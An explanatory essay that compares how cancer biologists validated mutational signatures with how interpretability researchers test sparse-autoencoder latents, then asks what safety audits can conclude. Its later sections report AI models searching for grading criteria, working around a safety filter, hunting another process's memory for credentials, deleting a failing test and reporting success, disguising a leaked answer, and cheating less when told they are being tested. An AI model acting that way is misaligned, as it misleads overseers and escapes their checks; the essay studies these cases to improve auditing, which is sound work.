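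The same group then analysed almost five million mutations from 7,042 cancers of 30 types and reported 27 patterns in *Signatures of mutational processes in human cancer* (2013). They checked whether the mutations behind each pattern were genuine, where possible by sequencing the DNA again. Three patterns failed, and they lacked the samples to check two others. They counted the remaining 22 as 21 validated signatures because two look like versions of the same one. A validated signature in this sense consists of real mutations, but its cause may be unknown.

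The early evidence about causes was correlational. Signature 4 was more common in smokers, Signature 7 appeared in skin cancers, and Signature 11 appeared in patients who had taken temozolomide, a cancer drug that damages DNA. Zou, Owusu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models* that such links are only associations, because nobody controls what a patient is exposed to over a lifetime. In lung cancer, Signature 5 also increased with smoking, but it occurs in nine other types of cancer, most of which have no strong connection with tobacco.

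### Applying a known cause

Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected causes of cancer, one at a time. For most treatments, they chose a dose that killed roughly half the cells. They then grew colonies from single survivors and sequenced 324 colonies. Even untreated cells gained about 245 substitutions from growing in a dish, so the team subtracted this background pattern. They reported a signature only if treated cells had significantly more mutations than controls and the pattern clearly differed from the background.

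Of the 79 agents, 41 produced a substitution signature. The lack of a signature from the other 38 is weak evidence that they are harmless. In earlier research, one of them had produced a clear pattern in mouse cells. Many chemicals become dangerous only after the liver converts them, so Kucab and colleagues added liver enzymes in some experiments. Three agents produced a signature only with the enzymes, and three others only without them.

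A second experiment deleted genes instead of adding a source of DNA damage. In *Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors*, Zou, Koh and colleagues (2020) deleted 42 genes involved in copying or repairing DNA, again one at a time, and let the cells grow for 15 days. As a negative control, they deleted a gene unrelated to DNA repair. A genome with few mutations can differ from the control pattern by chance, so they also resampled the control to see how much its pattern would vary at each number of mutations.

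Nine of the 42 deletions produced a substitution signature. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their strict criteria probably missed weak signatures. A cell may also have more than one way to repair the same damage, so deleting a gene it uses can leave little trace. The team's data suggest, for example, that a second repair system can fix some of the oxidized DNA letters that the enzyme OGG1 would otherwise remove.

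### How close does a match have to be?

Both groups used cosine similarity to compare their laboratory signatures with those from tumours. The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because signatures have no negative entries and so even unrelated ones have some similarity. Two lists of 96 random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would have a similarity of about 0.75. Real signatures have sharper peaks, which lowers the similarity expected by chance, though not to zero.

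A high score can also point to the wrong cause:

| Cause applied in the laboratory | Signature from tumours | Cosine similarity | Likely cause in patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristolochic acid, a plant toxin | Signature 22, in patients exposed to the toxin | 0.99 | Yes |
| Simulated sunlight | Ultraviolet signature in skin cancer | 0.94 | Yes |
| Chemicals of a type found in tobacco smoke | Smoking signature in lung cancer | 0.84–0.95 | Yes, as part of a mixture |
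| Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and its breakdown product | Aristolochic acid signatures in liver and kidney cancer | 0.86–0.96 | No |
| Deletion of the repair gene *UNG* | Signature 30 | 0.88 | No |
| Deletion of *EXO1* or *RNF168* | Signature 5 | 0.89–0.90 | Uncertain |

Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene is chemically unrelated to aristolochic acid, but both attach to the DNA letter A and so cause similar mutations. Kucab and colleagues rule out dibenzo[a,l]pyrene because the patients' exposure to aristolochic acid is a better explanation. Zou and colleagues reject loss of *UNG* as the cause of Signature 30 because earlier research had linked the signature to loss of another gene, *NTHL1*, whose enzyme repairs similar damage. In both cases the similarity score narrowed the list of possible causes, but researchers needed other knowledge to choose between them.

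An experiment can also fail to reproduce a signature even when its proposed cause is correct. Temozolomide did not reproduce Signature 11 in the stem cells, although that signature had appeared in patients who took the drug. It produced a quite different pattern, in which 78% of the mutations changed T to C. Kucab and colleagues suggest that these cells efficiently repair one kind of damage from alkylating drugs such as temozolomide but leave another kind unrepaired. If so, the drug could still cause Signature 11 in tumours that repair DNA differently.

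Experiments on roundworms support this explanation. *Mutational signatures are jointly shaped by DNA damage and repair* describes 2,717 genomes from normal worms and 53 strains with faulty DNA repair, after exposure to 11 sources of DNA damage. Combining an exposure with a repair defect changed the rate or pattern of mutations in 41% of the experiments. The same cause can therefore leave different signatures, so a failed match doesn't rule it out.

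### A signature whose cause was unknown

Researchers already believed that sunlight and smoking caused the signatures attributed to them, so reproducing those signatures mainly confirmed this. *Mutational signature in colorectal cancer caused by genotoxic pks+ E. coli* (Pleguezuelos-Manzano, Puschhof and colleagues, 2020) explained a component whose cause nobody knew. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. Over five months, the researchers repeatedly injected one such strain into organoids, tiny pieces of human intestine grown from stem cells.

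Some organoids received the same strain without one gene that it needs to make active colibactin, and others received only dye. Both strains slightly reduced the organoids' survival compared with dye alone, so the altered strain was the more informative control. It removed only the toxin and kept the bacteria's other effects.

The toxin-producing bacteria left a distinctive signature in which T changed to another base, mostly in the sequences ATA, ATT and TTT. Neither control showed it. When Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues put the missing gene back into the altered strain, the signature returned, with a similarity of 0.95 to the original. In organoids from a second cell line, the similarity was only 0.77, which would be unconvincing by itself, but the accompanying pattern of small deletions had a similarity of 0.93.

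They then ran NMF on the mutations from 496 metastatic colorectal cancers. Without any information about colibactin, NMF produced a signature with a similarity of 0.95 to the one from the organoids. While they were revising their paper, another group reported an unexplained signature in healthy colon tissue that also closely matched the organoid signature. That group had concluded from the family tree of the cells that the unknown cause was active only in early childhood. An unsupervised method had thus found the same component that a separate experiment had produced from a known cause.

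The experiment identifies the toxin more firmly than the bacterium, because several other bacteria can carry the genes for colibactin (*Enrichment of colibactin-associated mutational signatures in unexplained colorectal polyposis patients*). The signature also doesn't show that the toxin caused a particular patient's cancer. Only 2.4% of the mutations known to drive colorectal cancer fit colibactin's pattern, so most of the mutations colibactin causes could be harmless.

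### Artefacts, splits and unexplained signatures

The list of signatures has grown since 2013. Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*, reported 49 substitution signatures, and *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer*, a 2025 review, counts at least 99. Some of the growth came from splitting older signatures, such as the ultraviolet signature, which now has four versions, and Signature 17, which has two. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, and in both cases it is unclear whether the larger list describes more causes or the same causes in finer detail.

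Other signatures turned out to be laboratory artefacts. *Deep learning model accurately classifies metastatic tumors from primary tumors* uses 78 substitution signatures from the standard catalogue, or 60 when it excludes possible sequencing artefacts. The source of one artefact, SBS45, is well understood. *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* explains that the DNA letter G can oxidize during sample preparation, which causes the sequencing machine to report mutations that the patient never had.

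SBS45 would pass many of the usual tests because it is a real pattern with a chemical cause. It can recur from run to run, improve the reconstruction and appear in data from different hospitals. Oxidized G also causes mutations inside living cells. When Zou and colleagues deleted the gene for OGG1, which removes oxidized G, the resulting pattern of mutations resembled Signature 18, a genuine tumour signature. An experiment that only established oxidation as the cause would therefore not show whether the damage happened in the patient or in the test tube.

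Many signatures still have no established cause. Signature 5 was in the 2013 list, and researchers have found several things that correlate with it, but *Topography of mutational signatures in non-small cell lung cancer* still describes its origin as unclear. Zou and colleagues suspect that it has several causes, since deleting either of two very different genes produced a similar signature. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single cause for each component.

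### Changing a component inside a network

Interventions on a neural network are much faster than these experiments. Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues needed months to expose their organoids, but an interpretability researcher can change one latent while keeping everything else in the model the same, run the model again on the same text, and compare the two outputs within seconds.

The two common interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its amount to zero, to see what the model does without it. Steering adds a component or increases its amount to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If a latent represents French, ablating it should make French words less likely, and steering with it should make the model more likely to write in French.

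The simplest way to edit a latent is to change its amount and give the model the SAE's new reconstruction. This also throws away everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the loss can do more damage than the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error. If h is the original activation, z the latents' amounts and z′ the edited amounts, the error is e = h − (b + Dz), and the edited activation is

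h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

For example, suppose the activation is (10, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (9, 3), so the error is (1, 1). One latent has the direction (1, 0) and an amount of 5. If we set that latent to zero and use the new reconstruction, we get (4, 3), which differs from the original activation by (−6, −1). The formula gives (5, 4), which differs by (−5, 0), exactly the latent's contribution. The formula also leaves the activation unchanged when an edit changes no latent.

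Even if an edit keeps the error, it may create an activation that the model would never produce, and a model may behave oddly on any such input. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size, using amounts that occur on real text, and measuring effects that the edit should not have.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a control of this kind. To find which words each latent should promote, they multiplied its direction by the weights that turn activations into predicted words. They selected latents whose top words were closely related, such as "freezer" and "ice", and ablated 100 of them per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each one with a latent that was active at the same position and had a direction of matching length, but did not promote a coherent group of words.

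In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the selected latent changed the score of its top word by more than ablating the other latent did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latents. The experiment confirms a prediction that was made before the intervention and without example texts. However, Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text that activated it most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller. Only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-9B met their criteria, and the test doesn't show what the rest do. The test is also partly a check on arithmetic, especially in late layers, because removing a direction that the output weights map to "ice" should lower the score for "ice".

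### Steering with NMF components

A relative of NMF has also found its way into neural networks. Ordinary NMF cannot handle negative activations. Semi-NMF allows the data and the components' directions to have either sign and requires only the amounts to be non-negative:

X ≈ WH, with H ≥ 0

In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied this factorization to the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately. Each component is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the matrix H shows which tokens activate it. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these components steered the models better than SAE latents or difference-in-means. Difference-in-means finds a concept's direction by subtracting average activations, similar to how Makelov and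 colleagues built their supervised dictionary.

Difference-in-means is a strong baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The best settings for the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

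Neither comparison shows which decomposition is correct, because a direction can steer well by combining several features that push the output the same way. The best direction for control might then be a poor description of what the model represents. The editing scores of SAEs with partly random directions are another reason to compare any steering result with a random baseline.

### An edit that works through an unused path

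Even a well-controlled edit can succeed for the wrong reason. An earlier paper by Makelov and colleagues (2024) shows how this happens. Suppose a network represents a concept as x, which is either +1 or −1, and one layer's activation consists of three numbers, (x, 0, x). The first number records the concept, but no later layer reads it. The second is zero on every ordinary input, although the output would respond if it changed. The third carries the concept to the output, which is

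output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

A researcher proposes that the concept lies along a direction made of equal parts of the first two numbers. To test this, the researcher takes an input with x = −1 and replaces its activation's component along that direction with the component from an input with x = +1. This raises the average of the first two numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 by adding 1 to each. The activation changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 2 − 1 = +1, the same output the network gives when x is +1.

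Ablation would wrongly appear to confirm the result. In the unedited network, the third number alone produces the output, and the proposed direction contributes nothing. Yet setting the component along that direction to zero turns (−1, 0, −1) into (−0.5, 0.5, −1), and the output becomes 0, as though the network had lost the concept. This happens because the edit uses the first number, which does not affect the output, to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second.

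The researcher could detect the problem by replacing each number separately. Replacing the first alone has no effect on the output, and replacing the second alone changes nothing because it is zero for both inputs. The researcher could also notice that the edit gave the second number a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. Both checks are harder in a real model with thousands of dimensions, because nobody knows beforehand how to divide a direction into parts. If an auditor steers a model along a supposed deception direction and it starts to lie, the auditor has found a way to make it lie, but the model may lie in a different way when nobody is steering it.

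### A real component without an effect

Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. Suppose a model refuses a request when either of two latents is active, and the strength of the refusal equals the larger of their amounts. If both amounts are 3, removing one latent leaves the strength at 3, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablates latents one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The 33 gene deletions that left no signature are similarly ambiguous, because another repair system may have taken over.

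If a backup latent might be masking the effect of an ablation, researchers can ablate latents in groups, but an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs. They can also look for inputs on which only one of the latents is active, where removing it should have a visible effect. Both methods work best when researchers already have some idea of what the backup might be.

### Could researchers apply the cause instead?

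Biologists studying mutations applied a known cause and looked for the component, which tests whether the component reflects that cause. Researchers who steer a neural network work in the opposite direction, changing the component and looking for an effect, which tests what the component can do. Because the tests measure different things, a component can pass either one and fail the other.

The simplest way to intervene on a network is to change its input. A researcher can write pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest and see whether the latent responds to the difference. This tests when the latent is active, but not why the network has it. Testing why requires changing the training, which is closer to what the biologists did. Researchers have used training to plant behaviours in models, but they have mostly tested whether an auditor can then identify the behaviour, rather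 than whether a component that an SAE had already found in ordinary models appears.

An experiment modelled on the colibactin study would have four steps:

1. Find an unexplained latent in an ordinary model, and form a hypothesis about which training data produced it.
2. Take a version of the model from before it had this latent, and train two copies on text that differs only in the suspected ingredient.
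3. Train SAEs on both copies without labels, and check whether a matching latent appears only in the copy that received the ingredient.
4. Give the ingredient to the other copy, and check whether the latent appears there too.

The second copy corresponds to the bacteria without the toxin. It would also need further training, because any further training can change a model's activations. Leaving it without that training would be like injecting only dye. The researchers would also need several SAEs for each copy, because a single SAE could miss the latent by chance.

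Deciding whether two latents match is harder than it was for mutations. The 96 classes mean the same thing in every tumour, but two separately trained models have no common coordinates. Copies of the same model stay comparable for a while, though further training can move their directions. Researchers could instead run both models on a fixed collection of texts and compare which texts activate each latent, so that the texts serve as the 96 classes did. They would still need to include texts that distinguish similar causes. Otherwise they might confuse two causes, as anyone relying on similarity scores alone would have confused aristolochic acid with dibenzo[a,l]pyrene.

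Researchers could feasibly repeat a short final stage of training if the model acquired the latent then, but if it acquired the latent early on, they would have to repeat most of the original training, which is practical only for small models. Even a clear result would show only where the latent came from. To find out whether the model uses it, they would still have to ablate it in the copy that received the ingredient and see whether the behaviour changes.

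## What would a safety audit need from a decomposition?

An auditor may use a decomposition to support four kinds of claim about a model: that a dangerous property is present, that it is stronger than in an earlier model, that it causes some behaviour, or that it is absent. A decomposition good enough for one of these claims may be useless for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is present | Cases where the component is active and a reader who ignores the component still finds the property |
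| It is stronger than in an earlier model | The same measurement on the same texts in both models, and a check that the component means the same in each |
| It causes a behaviour | An edit that changes the behaviour, edits of the same size that do not, and signs that the component matters when nobody edits it |
| It is absent | A known rate of detecting properties of this kind, on inputs where the property would show |

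Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its Claude models, show how one developer has handled all four.

### Finding a property that is there

One well-checked case can show that a property is present, even if the decomposition misses much else. Anthropic used SAE latents to look for such cases while training Claude Mythos Preview (system card, April 2026). It picked latents for a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking, then regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these latents had its highest activation in the top 1% of a comparison set.

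That threshold flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for every latent, so a flag means little by itself. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped groups in which the audited model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They then read the most worrying transcripts themselves. In one, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the audited model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. Anyone can confirm the search from the commands the model issued, so the researchers could use the latent to decide where to look without having to trust its label.

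Claims about what a model recognizes are harder to confirm. In another transcript, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then left a place in the script for the user to add the setting later. Latents for evasion and policy violations were active as it wrote this, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic compared them with descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe single activations in words, which presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor with only the latents' labels might have reported deliberate wrongdoing.

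The verbalizer reads the same activations as the SAE, and Anthropic warns that its output can include invented details. Anthropic's researchers ran something close to a negative control. In automated audits, where another AI model puts Claude into risky scenarios, Claude's text or the verbalizer's output showed signs in 7.6% of Claude's turns that it thought it was being tested. The rate was about 0.3% in 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, so the verbalizer doesn't produce signs of a test everywhere. But the coding sessions were much less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes work might produce more false signs.

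In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The blocked script shows why "aware" needs a precise definition, since a model can represent that an action breaks a rule without treating the rule as a reason to stop.

### Is it stronger than before?

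Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a comparison between an early version of the model and the final one. Researchers trained an SAE on a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and applied it to both versions. For each of several sets of texts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen.

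Latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. On one set of scenarios, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" rose the most. For that set, the researchers measured the latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise. The latents hardly changed on ordinary documents, which suggests that the SAE was not responding more strongly to everything.

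The same rankings included latents for colons in data files and for JavaScript code. Researchers had to choose which of the latents that had risen to pursue, and they wrote some of the important labels by hand. This is a reasonable way to generate a hypothesis, but researchers could selectively notice the latents that fit a story.

Anthropic justified using one SAE on several versions of a model by checking that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. That check could miss a change in what an individual latent means. In later work on Mythos Preview, its researchers found that amplifying the same latent often had different effects at different points in post-training. A rise in a latent's activity might therefore mean that the model has more of a property, or that it now uses the same direction for something else.

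Comparing separate models is harder still. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape its choices. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

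This apparent increase would also show up if the tools had become more sensitive. Suppose awareness of a test shapes two models' choices in half of each model's transcripts, and the tools detect this 86% of the time in one model and 72% in the other. The measured rates would be 43% and 36%. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the tools detect known cases equally often in both models, using, for example, prompts that openly announce a test.

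### Does it cause the behaviour?

A score of 6 or more means that, in the judge's reading, the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of testing to a concrete choice. It doesn't show what the model would have done without that awareness. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Anthropic attempted such an estimate for Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers chose ten SAE latents related to fakeness, fiction or AI safety, and calculated four directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". To suppress each direction, they steered the activations the opposite way while running the model on 100 tempting scenarios.

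Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents with the same strength, which reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour.

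That control rules out the simplest objection, that any strong perturbation would make the model misbehave. But ten random latents are a small sample. If 26% of all latents had this effect, a random ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing a few hundred random latents would be a much stricter control, and each would only require running the same scenarios again.

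Anthropic also considers the explanation that the directions mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing them directly weakens the model's ethics. The researchers think this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents concern good or bad conduct. However, they cannot rule it out, and SAE latents often absorb features that occur alongside their own.

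The results also varied between scenarios. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on a test of research sabotage and had no effect on a test involving financial crimes. On the tempting scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering, more than the steered model did at its worst. Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

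An edit that works may still act through a path the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also checked unedited behaviour. They took 1,000 responses from the early version, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four of the latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The latents probably play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they account for little of its variation. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a successful targeted intervention as moderate evidence about a mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling it strong. The Sonnet 4.5 study reports a successful intervention and a weak correlation in unedited responses, but no test of alternative pathways.

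The work on Mythos Preview shows how a simple steering test can mislead. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and began searching another process's memory for them, while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying the latent made the model search less and often refuse to continue, whereas we would expect more searching if the latent drove the behaviour. Suppressing the latent also reduced the searching, because the model then pursued the task by ordinary means and never considered the risky approach.

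Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its badness. Slight amplification may bring up the action, while strong amplification may trigger a refusal. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification mostly produced refusals. An auditor who tried only one strength could have concluded that the latent encourages the behaviour, prevents it or has no effect.

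### Showing that a property is absent

Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed most during Sonnet 4.5's post-training. It counts this as some evidence against strategic deception, but calls the experiments "far from airtight". The SAE has limits, and a ranking of changes would also leave out any property that was equally strong in the early and final versions.

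An example from Mythos Preview shows what an SAE can miss. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests. The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders.

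Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the theme recurred at many tokens, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant latent. The instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests, which gave the model reason to represent grading, but the verbalizer could also have invented the theme from that mention. The researchers did not test whether these thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior. If Anthropic is right, an auditor using only the SAE would have wrongly concluded that the model was not considering how its work would be graded.

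In another transcript, Mythos Preview wrote a database query that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It then submitted that answer, with a confidence interval widened to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the query was an accident. That may be right, but the inactive latents are weaker evidence of an accident than the active ones were of the later cover-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that information may be present even when a latent is inactive, since feature splitting and absorption can both keep a latent from activating when its concept is present.

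### Searching for known and unknown properties

In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured how much information an SAE can miss. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. The data combined harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The hardest test used requests from different sources and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

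SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe on this test. The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests, with an AUC above 0.999. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data, and probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

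To find out whether the SAE had lost the information, Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe scored about 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on the training data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the information that generalizes best. An auditor who searched this SAE for a harmful-intent latent would have found nothing adequate, although the activations contained almost everything needed to recognize harmful intent.

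The team gives several possible reasons, which the experiment can't distinguish. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or it may have had equally good latents for accidental patterns, so that training a probe wouldn't favor the latents for the relevant concepts.

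This result and similar ones elsewhere, including the probing comparisons of Kantamneni and colleagues, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures, as they had in this project. One of the best latents for separating the two kinds of request responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Finding this let the team correct the data before training the probes they were comparing with SAEs. Later work fits this narrower role. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2025 report, also co-authored a December 2025 toolkit for analysing text data with SAEs, which Peng and colleagues cite as an example of discovery.

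Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which researchers name the concept beforehand, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model more flattering. Many other methods can detect or change a concept once someone has named it. Finding concepts that nobody has thought of is harder, and SAEs have done better at that. In one project, researchers used an SAE to find which properties of a chatbot's answers predicted human raters' preferences. They found that raters in some of the data favoured toxic answers, which would teach a model trained on those preferences to be toxic.

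The strongest part of this argument is that researchers no longer need the SAE after a discovery. Once it has led them to suspect that toxic answers win, they can label the answers for toxicity directly and count the wins. It then does little harm if the latent failed to activate on some toxic answers or activated on a few harmless ones. But detection and steering use the latent itself, so every error in the latent is an error in the result.

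Anthropic's practice roughly follows this division. Its researchers noticed the latents for fake content in Sonnet 4.5 through an SAE. By Mythos Preview, the model's awareness of being tested was a known concern, and they suppressed it with directions computed from labelled prompts instead of with SAE latents.

Researchers can check a concept that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) suggests and catch a false discovery, but they have nothing to check if the SAE misses the concept. These checks therefore help with claims that a property is present, but not with claims that it is absent. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the auditor has found properties that were present.

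### How much is a clean result worth?

Planted behaviours can provide that record. Suppose an auditor investigates 20 models, each with a different planted behaviour, and finds all 20. If the auditor's true miss rate is m, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − m)²⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

Even an auditor who finds all 20 behaviours in a test could be missing up to 14% of such behaviours, at 95% confidence. With one miss in 20, the limit would be about 22%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to find 299 behaviours without a miss.

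These numbers hold only if the behaviours are independent samples of the kind the auditor cares about. Finding the same behaviour in several models adds less evidence than finding a different behaviour in each. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If an auditor found the planted behaviour in every model, the limit would be 5% if every model were treated as independent, but 19% if each behaviour were counted once. However many planted behaviours the auditor finds, the limit applies only to behaviours like those planted.

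The consequences for a new model also depend on how likely the property was in the first place. Suppose 5% of models like this one have a dangerous property. The audit detects it in 80% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm in 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the property, and the audit misses 10 of them. Of the 950 harmless models, 855 pass. The probability that a model that passed has the property is therefore

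10 ÷ (10 + 855) = 1.2%

The clean result has reduced the risk to about a quarter of what it was. But the figure of 80% probably comes from planted behaviours, which narrow training can make unusually easy to find. If the audit detects only 30% of natural cases, it misses 35 of the 50 models, and the probability becomes

35 ÷ (35 + 855) = 3.9%

That is barely below the original 5%. The auditor sees the same clean result in both cases and cannot tell from it which figure applies.

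A second audit can help if it fails for different reasons. With 80% sensitivity and independent errors, passing both audits would lower the probability from 1.2% to about 0.3%. If the second audit used the same SAE and missed exactly the same models, the probability would stay at 1.2%.

Developers do make claims of absence, and they support them with several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that broadly affects its behaviour and has gone unnoticed. Its four arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training processes, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments not sharing a weakness. The report acknowledges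 that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect at least the two arguments that rely on how models behaved when tested.

In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were evidence of how models had actually behaved.

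### When the subject can respond to the test

The calculations treat the detection rate as a fixed property of the audit. Biologists can do this when they deconvolve tissue, because a tissue sample isn't affected by plans to analyse it. But a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and its developers may train it in ways that change what the test detects.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a tentative example of the change in behaviour. In a programming task that invites cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, so the size of the effect elsewhere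 is unknown. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result adds weight to cheema's request for measurements of how awareness changes behaviour.

Training can weaken a test even if the model never recognizes the test. If developers rewarded a model for keeping a deception latent inactive, the model could become more honest, or it could come to represent deception in a way that the latent doesn't detect. The latent would look the same in both cases. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it never used latents' activity directly as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed problems in training that the latents had helped reveal. Fixing a faulty training task is much safer than training against the latent, because it removes a cause of the behaviour.

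Repeated testing can also let a dangerous model pass, even if nobody trains it against the detector. Suppose a developer retrains a model each time an audit finds a dangerous property, but the retraining never removes it. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of missing the property, the chance that a version passes within five attempts is 67%. An auditor who saw only the final result would not know about the earlier failures. The DREAM Challenge's organizers limited a milder form of this problem by relying mostly on first submissions. A developer could similarly keep some tests out of development, use them once on the finished model, and publish the results of every earlier audit.
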